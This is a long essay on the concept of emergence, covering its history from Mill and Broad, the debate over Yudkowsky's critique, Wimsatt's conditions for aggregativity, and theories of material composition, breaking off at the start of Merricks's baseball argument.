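# Emergence as a concept in philosophy, physics, biology and social science

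## What emergence means and where the idea came from

Emergence is the idea that a whole can have properties or behaviour that its parts lack, even though it consists only of those parts. Philosophers debate it in relation to life, mind and the unity of the sciences. Physicists, biologists and social scientists apply the word to magnets, bird flocks and traffic jams, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

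A gas in a flask is about the simplest example of emergence, because the gas has a temperature but its individual molecules do not. Each molecule has a mass, a position and a velocity, and the temperature of the gas is proportional to the molecules' average kinetic energy. This average is useful only when there are many molecules. In *What is emergence, after all?*, Abbas Rizi (2025) estimates that the temperature of N molecules fluctuates by a fraction of roughly 1/√N, which is ten per cent for a hundred molecules and less than a hundred-billionth for a litre of air.

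The temperature of a gas depends on its molecules and cannot change unless their motions change. It is also, in some sense, new or independent. If the molecules' velocities were swapped at random, the temperature would stay the same, and engineers used laws about temperature and pressure while chemists were still arguing over whether atoms existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes emergence in general as this combination of dependence and autonomy. That puts it between two more extreme views. Dualists deny that some things, such as minds, depend on matter in this way, and reductionists deny that the whole has any real independence from its parts.

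Most of the disagreement is over how independent a property must be of the underlying parts to count as emergent. In *Emergence*, the physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) calls a property emergent if the individual parts do not have it, so the shine of gold and the hardness of diamond both count. In *L'émergence, les modèles de réduction et le mental*, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim (2000) took emergentists to be making a stronger claim, that nobody could predict or explain an emergent property from the conditions underlying it. The temperature of a gas is emergent by McKenzie's definition but not by the one Kim attributes to emergentists.

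### Reduction, supervenience, physicalism and causal closure

A micro-level description of a system covers its parts, and a macro-level description covers the whole. For the gas, a list of every molecule's position and velocity is a micro description, and "two litres at 20 degrees" is a macro one. An enormous number of micro arrangements fit that one macro description. Philosophers call this multiple realisability.

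On the account that the American philosopher Ernest Nagel made standard in the mid-twentieth century, one theory reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's, usually with the help of principles that connect the two vocabularies. The textbook example is the gas law. Suppose a cubic box with sides of length L holds N molecules of mass m. A molecule that hits a wall at speed u and bounces back delivers a momentum of 2mu and returns after a time 2L/u, so it exerts an average force of mu²/L. Adding up the forces from all the molecules, dividing by the area of the wall, and allowing for the fact that the molecules move equally in all three dimensions gives PV = Nm⟨v²⟩/3, where P is the pressure, V the volume and ⟨v²⟩ the average squared speed.

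Mechanics alone can't take the derivation further, because it has no term for temperature. A bridge principle must supply one: kT = m⟨v²⟩/3, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Substituting this gives PV = NkT, the law that experimenters had already found without tracking individual molecules. Someone who thinks a macro law is irreducible can therefore argue either that the derivation fails or that the bridge principle is a brute fact that nothing at the micro level explains.

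Supervenience is a weaker relation, and it can hold even if nobody can derive the macro properties from the micro ones. Macro properties supervene on micro properties if there can be no macro difference without some micro difference. Two flasks whose molecules move in exactly the same way have the same temperature, though two flasks at the same temperature may have molecules that move differently. In Kim's formal version from 1984, whatever has a macro property F also has some micro property G, and, necessarily, anything that has G has F.

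The word "necessarily" has a strong and a weak sense. In the strong sense, G without F is absolutely impossible, so F seems to be nothing over and above G. In the weak sense, G comes with F only because of the laws of nature. F is then something further, and under different laws G might have existed without it.

Physicalists hold that the fundamental physical facts, those about particles and their laws, fix all the others, including facts about storms, cells and headaches. Philosophers usually take this to entail causal closure, the principle that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. If closure holds, then when someone jerks a hand away from a hot stove, physical events in the nerves and muscles are enough to move the hand. A macro property that affected matter in a way the particles' own interactions did not would violate closure and therefore contradict physicalism.

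Writers also differ over what sort of thing emerges. Mark Bedau, in *Emergence*, the 2008 anthology he edited with Paul Humphreys, lists properties, substances, processes, patterns and laws among the candidates. The choice matters because an emergent law can connect properties that are not emergent. The verb "emerges" also has two senses, synchronic (a relation at a single time) and diachronic (a process over time). A memory of one's fifteenth birthday emerges from a brain state that exists at the same moment, whereas a traffic jam emerges as the road fills with cars. Philosophers mostly discuss the synchronic sense, while scientists more often have the diachronic one in mind.

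### From Mill to Broad

The idea is much older than the word. Aristotle held that human mental powers require a particular arrangement of the four elements but are distinct from any powers of the elements. Seventeenth-century mechanists left little room for this view. Descartes, for example, treated bodies as mechanisms and the mind as a separate substance. Kim notes in *Making Sense of Emergence* that modern histories usually start with John Stuart Mill.

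In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), Mill asked when we can work out the joint effect of several causes from what each does alone. We can do this in mechanics, where a body pushed north by one force and east by another ends up where it would have been had the forces acted one after the other. Even causes that cancel each other obey this rule, as when a stream fills a reservoir while a drain empties it. The rule fails in chemistry. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and a chemist has to run the experiment to find out what a new combination will do. Mill thought the rule also fails for living bodies. The tongue consists of gelatine, fibrin and similar substances, but no knowledge of these would let anyone predict that it can taste.

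Mill called the laws that govern such cases "heteropathic". They do not eliminate the old laws, since a compound still weighs exactly as much as its elements. Mill also thought an effect that is not the sum of its causes might still be derivable from them by some other rule. He expected that chemists might one day find fixed principles by which the properties of compounds arise from those of the elements, which could make chemistry a deductive science.

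The English writer George Henry Lewes introduced the word in *Resultants and Emergents*, a passage of his *Problems of Life and Mind* (1875). Lewes called an effect a resultant when one can trace each component's share in it, as with a planet's orbit, which combines the planet's straight-line motion with its fall towards the sun. He called it an emergent when the components differ in kind and one cannot trace their shares. Heat added to heat gives more heat, but heat added to different substances expands one, melts another and decomposes a third.

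G. H. Lewes, who coined the term "emergent", used water as a provisional example. He thought a mathematical formula might some day express the process that produces it, and that until then "we must regard the water as an emergent". He added that, strictly speaking, every real effect is an emergent, because nobody ever knows all the factors exactly. Critics have complained ever since about using the term for gaps in knowledge and about applying it to nearly everything.

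The word caught on only in the 1920s. Samuel Alexander (1920), in *The Order of Qualities*, arranged the world in levels: roughly motion, matter, matter with qualities such as colour, life, and mind. When processes at one level reach a certain complexity, a new quality appears, with its own laws of behaviour. Alexander thought no one could explain why that particular quality appears, and that the investigator must accept it with "natural piety". Conwy Lloyd Morgan (1921), in *Emergence*, applied the idea to evolution, where he thought something genuinely new appeared from time to time.

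The phrase "natural piety" makes Alexander sound more mystical than he was. He also wrote that the new quality is "expressible without residue" in terms of the processes below it. In the preceding chapter, *The Clue to Quality*, he maintained that a conscious process and its neural process are one process, which the person having it experiences from inside and others observe from outside. He argued that the mental quality still makes a difference, because a neural process that stopped being mental would no longer be the same neural process. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* interprets his levels as levels of explanation more than layers of the world.

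Later philosophers have worked from C. D. Broad's definition of emergence. In *The mind and its place in nature* (1925), Broad considered three ways to explain the difference between, for example, a living body and dead matter. A vitalist attributes it to a special ingredient in the living body, which the biologist Hans Driesch called an entelechy. Broad found this unsatisfactory because nobody has isolated an entelechy or transferred one from a living person to a corpse. A mechanist attributes the difference to structure, and thinks one could in theory deduce the behaviour of the whole from the parts and their arrangement. For example, someone who has never seen a clock but knows about springs and wheels can work out what it will do. An emergentist agrees that structure makes the difference but denies that the deduction is possible.

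More exactly, suppose every whole made of constituents A, B and C in a relation R has certain characteristic properties. Those properties are emergent if nobody could deduce them, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C "in isolation or in other wholes" of a different form. Broad's example was silver chloride. The elements completely determine the compound in the sense that whenever silver and chlorine combine in the right way, the compound has its characteristic properties, and nothing else has them. Yet as far as Broad knew, one could study silver, chlorine and all their other compounds forever without learning what silver chloride is like.

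He pointed out that even when two taps run into a tank, it does not follow by logic that their flows will add up, since the taps may share a pipe and each may run more slowly when both are open. Deducing the combined flow always requires a law of composition as well as facts about the parts. Mechanics has a simple one that holds across systems of every kind. Chemistry in 1925 seemed to have no such general law from which the law for silver chloride could be derived.

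Broad called laws that connect one level with the next "trans-ordinal" and laws that hold within a level "intra-ordinal". If living things form a level of their own, their power to reproduce might depend on a trans-ordinal law. Much about the beating of the heart might follow from ordinary chemistry and mechanics, and living things would have mass just as nonliving matter does.

Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who can see the structure of atoms directly, so that no failure of prediction could be due to bad mathematics. If chemistry is emergent, even the archangel cannot predict the properties of silver chloride without a sample. If chemistry is mechanistic, he can deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen combine, that the compound, ammonia, has three hydrogen atoms to each nitrogen atom, and that it dissolves readily in water. But he still cannot deduce how ammonia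 smells. He can predict changes in the lining of the nose and in the olfactory nerves, but he cannot know that any smell goes with them unless somebody tells him or he has smelled it himself.

Broad admitted that the apparent emergence of chemical and biological behaviour might reflect imperfect knowledge of microscopic structure, but he thought such ignorance could not, even in principle, explain the apparent emergence of smells and colours.

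### Decline and revival

Broad's book was the last major work of the movement that the philosopher Brian McLaughlin later named British Emergentism. In a 1992 paper, McLaughlin attributed the movement's fall to "advances in science, not philosophical criticism." Quantum mechanics, developed in the mid-1920s, let physicists explain why atoms bond, and molecular biologists later explained much of what had made life look special. McLaughlin also held that the emergentists' doctrine of special higher-level forces is false.

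Hilbert and Sartenaer, in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, reject this account, pointing to a series of philosophical attacks from the 1920s onward. Critics called the idea incoherent as early as 1924. Stephen Pepper argued in 1926 that emergentists must either tie the emergent so closely to its base that their view becomes ordinary materialism, or loosen the tie and become dualists. Others complained that "natural piety" was a refusal to give reasons. The logical empiricists, who dominated philosophy of science in the following decades and hoped to unify the sciences, also dismissed emergentism.

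The dates partly support Hilbert and Sartenaer, since some of these objections came before anyone had a quantum theory of the chemical bond. But a successful theory of bonding was still bound to weaken Broad's case, because he had offered chemistry as the most plausible example of emergence and had said that it was one only as far as anybody knew. Hilbert and Sartenaer also endorse an objection that seems unfair to Broad, which is that the laws of motion are no less empirical than those of chemistry. Broad had conceded this in his example of the taps. He was contrasting one general law of composition with a separate law for each compound.

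The chemists' success was also incomplete. Quantum calculations start from the Hamiltonian, an expression for a system's energy. Eric Scerri (2024) explains in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure* that two compounds with the same formula but different structures, such as ethanol and dimethyl ether, have identical Hamiltonians. Physicists cannot strictly derive either structure from the Hamiltonian alone, and philosophers of chemistry still argue over what this implies.

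Several developments revived interest in emergence. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that very different physical systems can share the same mental state, and Jerry Fodor later defended the autonomy of psychology and the other special sciences. Their arguments made Nagel's kind of reduction look much harder to carry out. From the 1970s scientists were finding and building non-linear systems with large-scale order that nobody had designed, and the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More is different" gave them a slogan. Philosophers of mind took up emergence because consciousness was proving hard to explain physically, as Broad had predicted. When Kim (2006) returned to the subject, he complained that people, especially scientists and science writers, were using the term too freely.

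Philosophers now distinguish weak from strong emergence. Macro behaviour is weakly emergent if the micro facts fix it and one could in principle derive it from them, but it is unexpected or, in Bedau's definition, derivable only by working through the steps. A macro property is strongly emergent, by David Chalmers's criterion, if it depends on the parts but nobody could deduce it from them even in principle. Many defenders of strong emergence also credit such properties with new causal powers. Physicalists can accept weak emergence but must deny strong emergence. Lewes's example of water, which counted as emergent until somebody found the formula, is an early case of weak emergence, and most arguments for strong emergence descend from Broad's example of the smell of ammonia.

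## Whether everything above the smallest particles is emergent

In the broad sense, a property is emergent if a whole has it and none of its parts do. The best-known modern version of the complaint that the word applies to nearly everything is *The Futility of Emergence*, an essay that the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published online in 2007. He compared emergence to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, and to vitalism. His argument has four steps:

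1. People usually define emergent phenomena as high-level behaviour that arises from the interaction of many low-level elements.
2. Everything larger than a quark (one of the particles that make up protons and neutrons) fits that definition.
3. A term that fits everything excludes nothing, so someone who learns that a thing is emergent can't predict anything new about it.
4. Therefore "intelligence is an emergent phenomenon" does not explain intelligence.

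Yudkowsky thought that calling a market crash emergent explained it no better than saying "It's not a quark!" He suggested deleting "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magical", to see whether the sentence then conveys any less. He thought that "human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" loses no meaning either way.

Yudkowsky accepted "X emerges from Y" as another way of saying "X arises from Y", provided that Y is a specific model that people can judge on its merits. Chemistry arises from interactions between atoms, and quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact, describes those interactions in detail. By this standard, "the pressure of a gas emerges from molecules hitting the walls" is acceptable when the derivation of the gas law follows it, but "pressure is an emergent phenomenon" is not an acceptable explanation, although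 it is true in the broad sense.

### What the broad definition excludes

The second step is the easiest to test, since a single property that a large object shares with its parts would be an exception. In *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, the pseudonymous DragonGod (2017) pointed to mass. Elementary particles such as electrons have mass, so the mass of a brick is not new. The brick's hardness is new, because no electron or atom is hard in that sense. Every large object therefore has some emergent properties and some that are not emergent. Yudkowsky's argument needs the second step to be true of properties, because intelligence is a property, but the step is true only of objects.

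A reader of Yudkowsky's essay proposed an exception from geometry. Four small equilateral triangles fit together into a larger one, which has the same shape as its tiles. By the definition, being triangular is therefore not emergent here. Six of the same tiles make a hexagon, and being hexagonal is emergent because none of the tiles is a hexagon.

In the comments on the essay, a reader asked whether superconductivity (the ability of some cold metals to carry a current with no resistance) and ferromagnetism (the permanent magnetism of iron) weren't perfect examples of emergence. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the problem was that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism were emergent too. A reader called Perplexed disagreed, arguing that the parts of a non-superconducting object are also non-superconducting, so nothing new appears.

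Perplexed was right about the logic. If no part has a property P, then every part lacks P, so lacking P can't be new in any whole made of those parts. The broad definition therefore never counts both a property and its absence as emergent for the same parts. A third reader suggested that Yudkowsky had meant ordinary conductivity, which single particles also lack. On that reading, his reply is true but doesn't count against the broad definition, because ordinary conductivity and superconductivity can both be emergent without everything being emergent.

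In a comment on DragonGod's reply, gjm raised a harder problem for the definition. A human brain weighs more than a kilogram and no neuron does, so by that definition "weighing more than a kilogram" is an emergent property of the brain, just as the ability to appreciate Mozart is. One can try to fix this by counting only kinds of property, such as mass, and not particular amounts. Another commenter proposed that a property is emergent only if it makes sense to ask how much of it the whole has, but not how much of it the parts have.

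gjm answered that people can decide more or less as they like where a question makes sense. If a neuron has a consciousness of zero, then consciousness stops being emergent. If an electron has no definite size, which is a defensible view in physics, then size becomes emergent. This seems to me the most damaging point against the broad definition, since it makes the verdict depend on how one describes the property.

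*The Material Mind*, a philosophical book on reduction and emergence, similarly concludes that it is hard to define "new" narrowly enough that not every property of a structured object counts. It proposes calling a property new only if it has new causal powers that correspond to new laws. That excludes "weighing more than a kilogram", but the definition depends on whether macro properties have causal powers of their own, which is disputed.

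### Newness and the relations between parts

McKenzie defends newness as the defining feature of emergence. In the July 2026 revision of his review, he lists volume, mass, charge and number of atoms as not emergent, because the value for the whole is the sum of the values for the parts. He discusses twelve other features that writers associate with emergence, such as unpredictability, order and sudden change, but leaves them out of the definition because nobody has shown that newness requires them or follows from them. For example, the density of water drops abruptly when it boils, yet McKenzie sees only a difference of degree between liquid and gas. He claims only that his definition is concrete enough to help sort out the other features, not that it is better than its rivals.

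The statistician Cosma Shalizi disagrees with McKenzie about two of the four exceptions. In *Emergent Properties*, a notebook page begun in the late 1990s, Shalizi counts both the volume of a gas and the number of its molecules as emergent in the weakest sense, because neither is a property of any single molecule. McKenzie could reply that the number of molecules is a sum in which each molecule counts as one, and that the volume of a flask of gas is likewise the sum of the volumes of its two halves. This is gjm's problem again, and both sides are right about gases.

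Shalizi also objects that the phrase "properties of the parts" is ambiguous. It may cover only what is true of each part on its own, or it may also cover relations between parts, such as their distances and the forces between them. No tile in the hexagon is hexagonal, but anyone who knows the tiles' shape and arrangement can deduce the hexagon. If relations don't count, emergent properties are everywhere and reductionists have no reason to object, since they have always held that parts interact.

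If relations do count, Shalizi thinks emergence becomes "a notion with teeth", because a property that nobody could deduce even from the parts and all their relations would show that reductionism is not universally true. He doesn't see how anyone could establish such a case, since a failure to deduce something may only show the limits of the people trying. His two readings roughly match the broad and strong senses of emergence. Showing that a property is new in the broad sense therefore shows nothing about strong emergence, and much of the confusion over the word comes from switching between the two senses.

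### Whether a label has to explain

In his last two steps, Yudkowsky assumes that a term is worthless if it doesn't explain or predict. DragonGod compared "emergent" with "recursive". A recursive procedure solves a problem by applying itself to smaller versions of it. Quicksort, for example, sorts a list by splitting it in two around a chosen item and sorting each piece the same way. Knowing that quicksort is recursive isn't enough to write it, but it does narrow the search. "Recursive" can also be replaced with "magical" in a sentence without making it ungrammatical, so a useful technical term would fail Yudkowsky's substitution test.

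DragonGod added that calling a property emergent does imply a prediction. If consciousness is an emergent property of the brain, then single neurons are not conscious to any degree. gjm replied that this tells us little new, since it means only that brains are conscious and neurons aren't. The claim still has content, because panpsychists deny it. They hold that even the simplest matter has some form of experience.

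The comparison with recursion only partly works. Recursive procedures have a common mechanism, and a programmer who knows that a procedure is recursive can ask when it stops and how much memory it needs. Things combine in so many ways that gjm doubted there could be a useful general theory of how wholes get properties that their parts lack. A classification can be useful without explaining anything, but the broad definition covers so many different things that it doesn't help much with any one of them.

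Other readers of Yudkowsky's essay said that in practice the word "emergent" rules out central control or deliberate design. People used to think that the queen directed a bee colony, whereas biologists now know that the colony's activity comes from many bees acting on their own. Likewise, a driver stuck in a jam might assume that there has been an accident ahead. The driver would learn from hearing the jam called emergent that ordinary driving in dense traffic is enough to cause it. In this sense of the word, a centrally planned economy is one of many things that are not emergent.

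It is also a different definition. A car's ability to drive is emergent in the broad sense because none of its parts can drive, but engineers designed the car to do so. Yudkowsky had said in 2009 that his critics always told him the word had a useful meaning, "And it's a different meaning every time." A commenter on DragonGod's reply quoted this remark, which was an answer to the programmer Eric Raymond. Raymond took "emergent" to mean that intelligence could not be explained in terms of neurons and groups of neurons alone.

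Disagreement over the definition of emergence causes practical trouble. Two people can both say that intelligence is emergent and believe they agree, when one means "nobody is in charge of the neurons" and the other means "no explanation in terms of neurons is possible". People also disagree about the meaning of "cause" and "intelligence", and such disagreement doesn't make a concept useless.

*Emergence Spirals*, a blog post from June 2025, defends the word "emergence" by narrowing its definition. It agrees that people overuse the term, and reserves it for systems that are more complex than the sum of their parts and easier to understand by comparing them with other large-scale things than by inspecting their components. Eyes, for example, have evolved independently more than twenty times, and it makes sense to call them all eyes because of what they do. A slime mould (a simple organism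 that spreads out in search of food) can grow a network of tubes much like the Tokyo rail system. The heat and noise that traffic produces don't count as emergent under this definition, because they add disorder.

The post then describes an "emergent cycle" in which constant friction disturbs a stable system, the system settles into a new balance, and that balance becomes the base for something else. Roads, for example, let people transport food on a large scale, which supported new kinds of commerce.

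This definition does exclude some things, but it wrongly excludes the temperature of a gas, a standard example of emergence, because a gas at a steady temperature is about as disordered as it can be. When readers asked what "complex" meant, the author answered "intricately ordered", which still leaves readers largely to judge for themselves what qualifies. The post also treats Yudkowsky as denying that large-scale descriptions are real or useful, but his essay does not deny this, and he argues elsewhere that people need several levels of description, although he places the levels in our maps of the world.

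One reader objected that the post had given a new concept an old name, which leaves the original criticism unanswered. The same reader had searched the web for "the power of emergence" and found an interview in which the science writer Steven Johnson called emergence "magical". The post's author took this as a figure of speech, and Johnson did go on to describe ants following simple rules. The search suggests that Yudkowsky had not invented the bad usage he criticized, but it can't show how common that usage is, since the reader chose a phrase likely to turn it up.

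### Wimsatt's test for a mere sum

The philosopher William Wimsatt avoids the question of newness. He starts from the cases in which a whole really is nothing more than the sum of its parts, and counts everything else as emergent to some degree. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, supposes that a formula gives the property of the whole in terms of the properties of the parts. The property is aggregative, in his term, if it meets four conditions:

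- **Swapping.** It stays the same when someone rearranges the parts or exchanges them for equivalent ones.
- **Adding.** When someone adds or removes parts, it changes at most in amount and not in kind.
- **Regrouping.** It stays the same when someone divides the system into parts differently and puts it back together.
- **Linearity.** The parts do not help or hinder one another in producing it.

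Mass meets all four conditions. Total mass is a sum, M = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ, and a sum doesn't depend on the order or grouping of its terms. McKenzie mentions a small exception in a footnote. By Einstein's equation E = mc², the energy that binds particles together affects their total mass. A helium nucleus has about 0.75 per cent less mass than two protons and two neutrons measured separately. In chemistry the difference is far too small for an ordinary balance to detect. Wimsatt allows for this exception, since physicists now treat mass and energy as conserved together, and he adds momentum and electric charge to the list of truly aggregative quantities. He says in a note that all the other known cases are also conserved physical quantities.

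McKenzie counts volume among the properties that are not emergent. Fifty millilitres of water added to another fifty make a hundred, but ethanol and water take up less space mixed than they do apart. *Liquid-Liquid Solution*, a reference page on mixtures, gives densities at 20 °C of 0.9982 grams per cubic centimetre for water, 0.7893 for ethanol and 0.9139 for a mixture of equal weights. Fifty grams of water therefore fill 50.1 millilitres and fifty grams of ethanol fill 63.3, a total of 113.4, while the mixture fills only 109.4, about 3.5 per cent less. This is partly because smaller molecules fit into the gaps between larger ones.

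The University of Wisconsin–Madison chemistry text *D8.1 Solubility* describes mixing 50 millilitres of each liquid to get roughly 98, and points out that the mixture weighs exactly as much as the two liquids did separately. Volume fails the linearity condition because the two kinds of molecule affect how closely they pack. It isn't new in McKenzie's sense, since each liquid already had a volume. A property can therefore depend on how the parts interact even when the parts have that property themselves.

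The stability of a stone arch fails all four conditions. Wimsatt's closest example is a pile of rocks, but the same reasoning applies to an arch. A mason can safely swap two identical stones, but not the wedge-shaped keystone at the top and a block from the base. Removing one stone may bring down the whole arch, whereas removing a gram from a kilogram leaves 999 grams. If a mason divides the arch down the middle, neither half can stand without the other.

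The linearity condition fails because each half holds the other up. Suppose each half weighs W, its centre of gravity lies a horizontal distance d inward from its foot, and the halves meet at height h. Gravity tips each half inward with a turning effect of W × d. The other half pushes back at the top with a horizontal force H, whose turning effect is H × h. The arch balances when H = Wd/h, provided the feet can't slide. If each half weighs 1,000 newtons, d is half a metre and h is two metres, the halves press against each other with a force of 250 newtons. An engineer can therefore deduce the arch's stability from the stones and their arrangement.

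Wimsatt's own verdicts on four properties show how differently the conditions can fail:

| Property | Swapping | Adding | Regrouping | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | met | met | met | met |
| Volume | met in part | met | met | fails |
| Critical mass of nuclear fuel (the amount that sustains a chain reaction) | met in part | fails | met | fails |
| Stability of a rock pile | met only for identical rocks | fails | fails | fails |

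The results also depend on how one divides the system and on what one holds fixed. Wimsatt's example is a chain of amplifiers. Three that multiply a signal by 2, 3 and 5 will multiply it by 30 in any order, so the total amplification seems to be aggregative. But this assumes that they stay in a single chain, since wiring some of them side by side can change the total. It also assumes perfect amplifiers. Suppose one amplifier multiplies by ten but can't put out more than five volts, and another device divides by ten. A one-volt signal comes out at one volt if it goes through the divider first and at half a volt if the amplifier comes first. Wimsatt thinks scientists often mistake a convenient approximation of this kind for a fact about the system.

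Wimsatt calls aggregativity "an almost impossibly strong demand", and counts eight of his ten main examples as apparent cases of emergence. This makes emergence normal for large-scale properties without making them mysterious, and *Aggregativity* (Wimsatt, 1997) presents his account as compatible with reduction. In an electronic oscillator, for example, the current swings back and forth. Neither the coil nor the capacitor does this alone, so the oscillation is emergent by Wimsatt's test, but it is also fully explicable, since a standard theory gives its frequency from the properties of the components.

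Some behaviour still isn't emergent on this test. A rock falling in a vacuum accelerates at the same rate however someone rearranges its pieces, because the forces between the pieces cancel out. In air the arrangement matters, and a crumpled sheet of paper falls faster than a flat one. So not all behaviour is emergent, but enough of it is that Yudkowsky was right to find the bare label uninformative. Wimsatt himself thinks that how the conditions fail is more interesting than the verdict "emergent". A chemist can use the missing four millilitres to study how molecules pack, and an engineer can use the fact that neither half of the arch stands alone to study the thrust between them.

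## Whether large objects are only aggregations of particles

An engineer can deduce an arch's stability from its stones, but this does not settle whether the arch is something in addition to them. Some philosophers hold that it is, others that the arch and the stones are the same thing, and others that arches do not exist.

Someone who calls a table "just particles" may mean that it contains nothing else, that it is identical to those particles, or that everything about it could be derived from them. These claims are separate. Broad, for example, accepted that ammonia contains only nitrogen and hydrogen but denied that anyone could deduce its smell from them. He may have been wrong about the smell, but his position was consistent. Someone can also accept that a table contains only particles but deny that it is identical to them, because tables and particles have different histories.

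### Objects that outlast their particles

According to Leibniz's Law, if A and B are identical, whatever is true of A is true of B. Suppose a carpenter replaces a table's broken leg. The table is still in the kitchen, but some of its original particles are in the bin. If the table were identical with its original particles, it would now be partly in the bin.

Living things replace their particles more thoroughly. In *When Are Objects Parts?* (1987), the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen took it as an empirical fact that none of the atoms that composed him ten years earlier still did. He supposed that those atoms had spread into a thin shell about eight thousand miles across, roughly the diameter of the earth, though he himself had not spread out.

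One can resist this argument by denying that the mended table is the old one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011) describes a version of the ancient Ship of Theseus puzzle, in which a crew replaces every plank of a ship over three hundred years while other people collect the old planks and build a second ship from them. Both ships have some claim to be the original. The puzzle suggests that "the same ship" is less definite than it sounds, but if no object survived the loss of a part, a car with a new bolt would be a different car.

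Another response is to treat a table as extended in time as well as space. Just as a road consists of different asphalt in different towns, on this view a table consists of different particles in different years. The table is then identical with a long series of particle stages, but not with the particles that make it up now. Van Inwagen rejected this view, saying he found it unintelligible.

A more direct defence of identity is composition as identity, the view that a whole just is its parts taken together, much as a six-pack is six cans. The usual objection is that a table is one thing and its particles are many, so by Leibniz's Law they differ. In *Failure or Boredom*, Claudio Calosi (2018) argued that defenders of the strong form of the view must either give up some of the ordinary rules for identity, such as Leibniz's Law, or accept that the only things that ever compose anything are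 single things composing themselves. The second option rules out tables with many parts, which the defenders wanted to keep.

The case that objects are not identical to their particles is therefore strong, at least for objects that last through time. But it does not show that tables have new powers. The mended table weighs what its present particles weigh, and an engineer who knew enough about those particles could still predict when it would collapse.

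### When things compose a further thing

Van Inwagen approached the subject through what he called the Special Composition Question: what would someone have to do to some objects, no two of which overlap, to make them compose a further object? Objects compose a thing if they are all parts of it and every part of it shares a part with at least one of them. The bricks of a brick house compose the house, and so do its northern and southern halves.

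The everyday view is that things sometimes compose a larger object, since the girders of the Eiffel Tower seem to compose something while the Eiffel Tower and the Moon do not. Van Inwagen considered four accounts of when things compose something.

Peter van Inwagen thought that contact is not enough for things to compose a further object, because no new object shaped like two people comes into existence when two people shake hands. He thought fastening is not enough either. If the two people's fingers became paralysed and locked together, they would be harder to move separately, but no third thing would exist. The same would be true if strong glue held their hands together. Even if a surgeon joined twins at the wrist so perfectly that nobody could find the boundary between them, he thought, the twins would not compose anything. He admitted that all four verdicts rest on intuition. His examples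 also all involve people, and someone who finds the verdicts obvious for people may not find them obvious for planks.

Peter van Inwagen argues in *Material Beings* (1990) that objects compose something only when their activity constitutes a life. On this view, there are cats and people, but no tables. In *Cryptobiosis and Composition*, Skowronski tests the view on organisms whose life processes stop and later restart. A tardigrade, a microscopic animal, can dry out almost completely and revive when it gets wet. If its activity has really stopped, van Inwagen's view seems to imply that the dried animal does not exist, although a researcher can see it through a microscope.

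The philosophers Kerry McKenzie and F. A. Muller (2016) use physics to say when things compose a further thing. They propose that this happens only sometimes, when the things are in a common bound state, which means roughly that separating them takes energy. The proposal covers atoms, molecules and tables. It also has consequences that some people will find odd, such as that the Earth and the Moon should compose a single object because gravity binds them.

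A general argument applies against every answer of this kind. Suppose a worker fits a hammer head onto a handle, a hair's breadth at a time. If the two pieces compose something at the end but not at the beginning, then either a hammer comes into existence at one exact moment or there is a period when it is indeterminate whether it exists. An exact moment seems arbitrary, since moving the head by a hair's breadth is too small a change to explain a new object. But if it is indeterminate whether the hammer exists, it is also indeterminate whether there are two things (the head and the handle) or three. That is hard to accept, because the sentence "there are exactly two things" contains no obviously vague word. The conclusion is that things always compose something or never do.

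People who reject it usually accept one of these oddities. For example, they may say that the phrase "there is" is itself vague, although it is hard to explain how it could be.

Universalism is the view that things always compose something, so the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey make up a single object. Universalists argue that when ordinary speakers say there are no such things, they are ignoring objects that do not interest them, just as someone who says "there's no beer" means there is none in the fridge.

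Van Inwagen argued against universalism by considering the atoms that composed him ten years ago, which have since scattered around the earth. If atoms compose something however far apart they are, then their arrangement should not affect which thing they compose. Those atoms would still compose van Inwagen, and he would be a shell around the earth. Universalists can avoid this conclusion by holding that objects are extended in time as well as space, so the argument is only as strong as the case against that view.

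Mereological nihilists say that things never compose anything, so only simples, or objects without parts, exist. Van Inwagen objected that he exists and is not a simple. Theodore Sider's *Van Inwagen and the Possibility of Gunk* (1993) raised a difficulty for van Inwagen's own account of composition. If matter could be divisible without end, with every part having further parts, there would be no simples for the rest of the world to consist of. Nihilists face the same difficulty, though Sider later defended nihilism.

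### Particles arranged tablewise

Nihilists replace "there is a table in the kitchen" with "there are particles arranged tablewise in the kitchen", and they do not think that people who see tables are hallucinating. In *Précis of Objects and Persons*, a summary of his 2001 book, Trenton Merricks (2003) explains such phrases by saying, roughly, that atoms are arranged statuewise if they would compose a statue, supposing that there were statues. Someone can understand this without believing in statues, just as one can say what would count as a unicorn without believing in unicorns.

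The restatement works well for simple sentences, and Merricks says that everyday beliefs about statues are "nearly as good as true". Plural sentences are harder to restate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by the philosopher Gabriel Uzquiano about sentences such as "some tables are touching each other". If "some tables" becomes "some particles arranged tablewise", the particles of all the tables are combined in one list. The new sentence doesn't specify which particles belong together, so it cannot express that one group touches another.

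Science is a larger test for nihilism, because scientists constantly refer to cells, rocks and instruments. In *Science and the Special Composition Question*, Andrew Brenner defends nihilism, pointing out that a microscope's image would not blur if its particles stopped composing a microscope but otherwise stayed the same. He thinks scientists assume composition without testing it, and use it because people find one flock easier to track than a thousand birds. Bagwell (2021), in *Eliminativism and Evolutionary Debunking*, is more doubtful that nihilists can restate scientific theories in terms of arranged simples without losing their generality. They would have to replace a law about cells with one that covers every group of simples arranged cellwise, without saying what those groups have in common.

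Nihilists also disagree about whether the restated sentence replaces the ordinary one or translates it. Gabriele Contessa argues in *One's a Crowd* (2014) that a nihilist about composition need not deny that there are tables. If "there is a table" is true whenever particles are arranged in the right way, the nihilist can say it too.

### Merricks's argument about the baseball

Nothing so far gives a reason to prefer arranged particles to tables, apart from simplicity and the puzzles about composition. Merricks offers one based on causes. When a baseball breaks a window, he argues, its atoms do all the work:

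1. The baseball's atoms, acting together, shatter the window.
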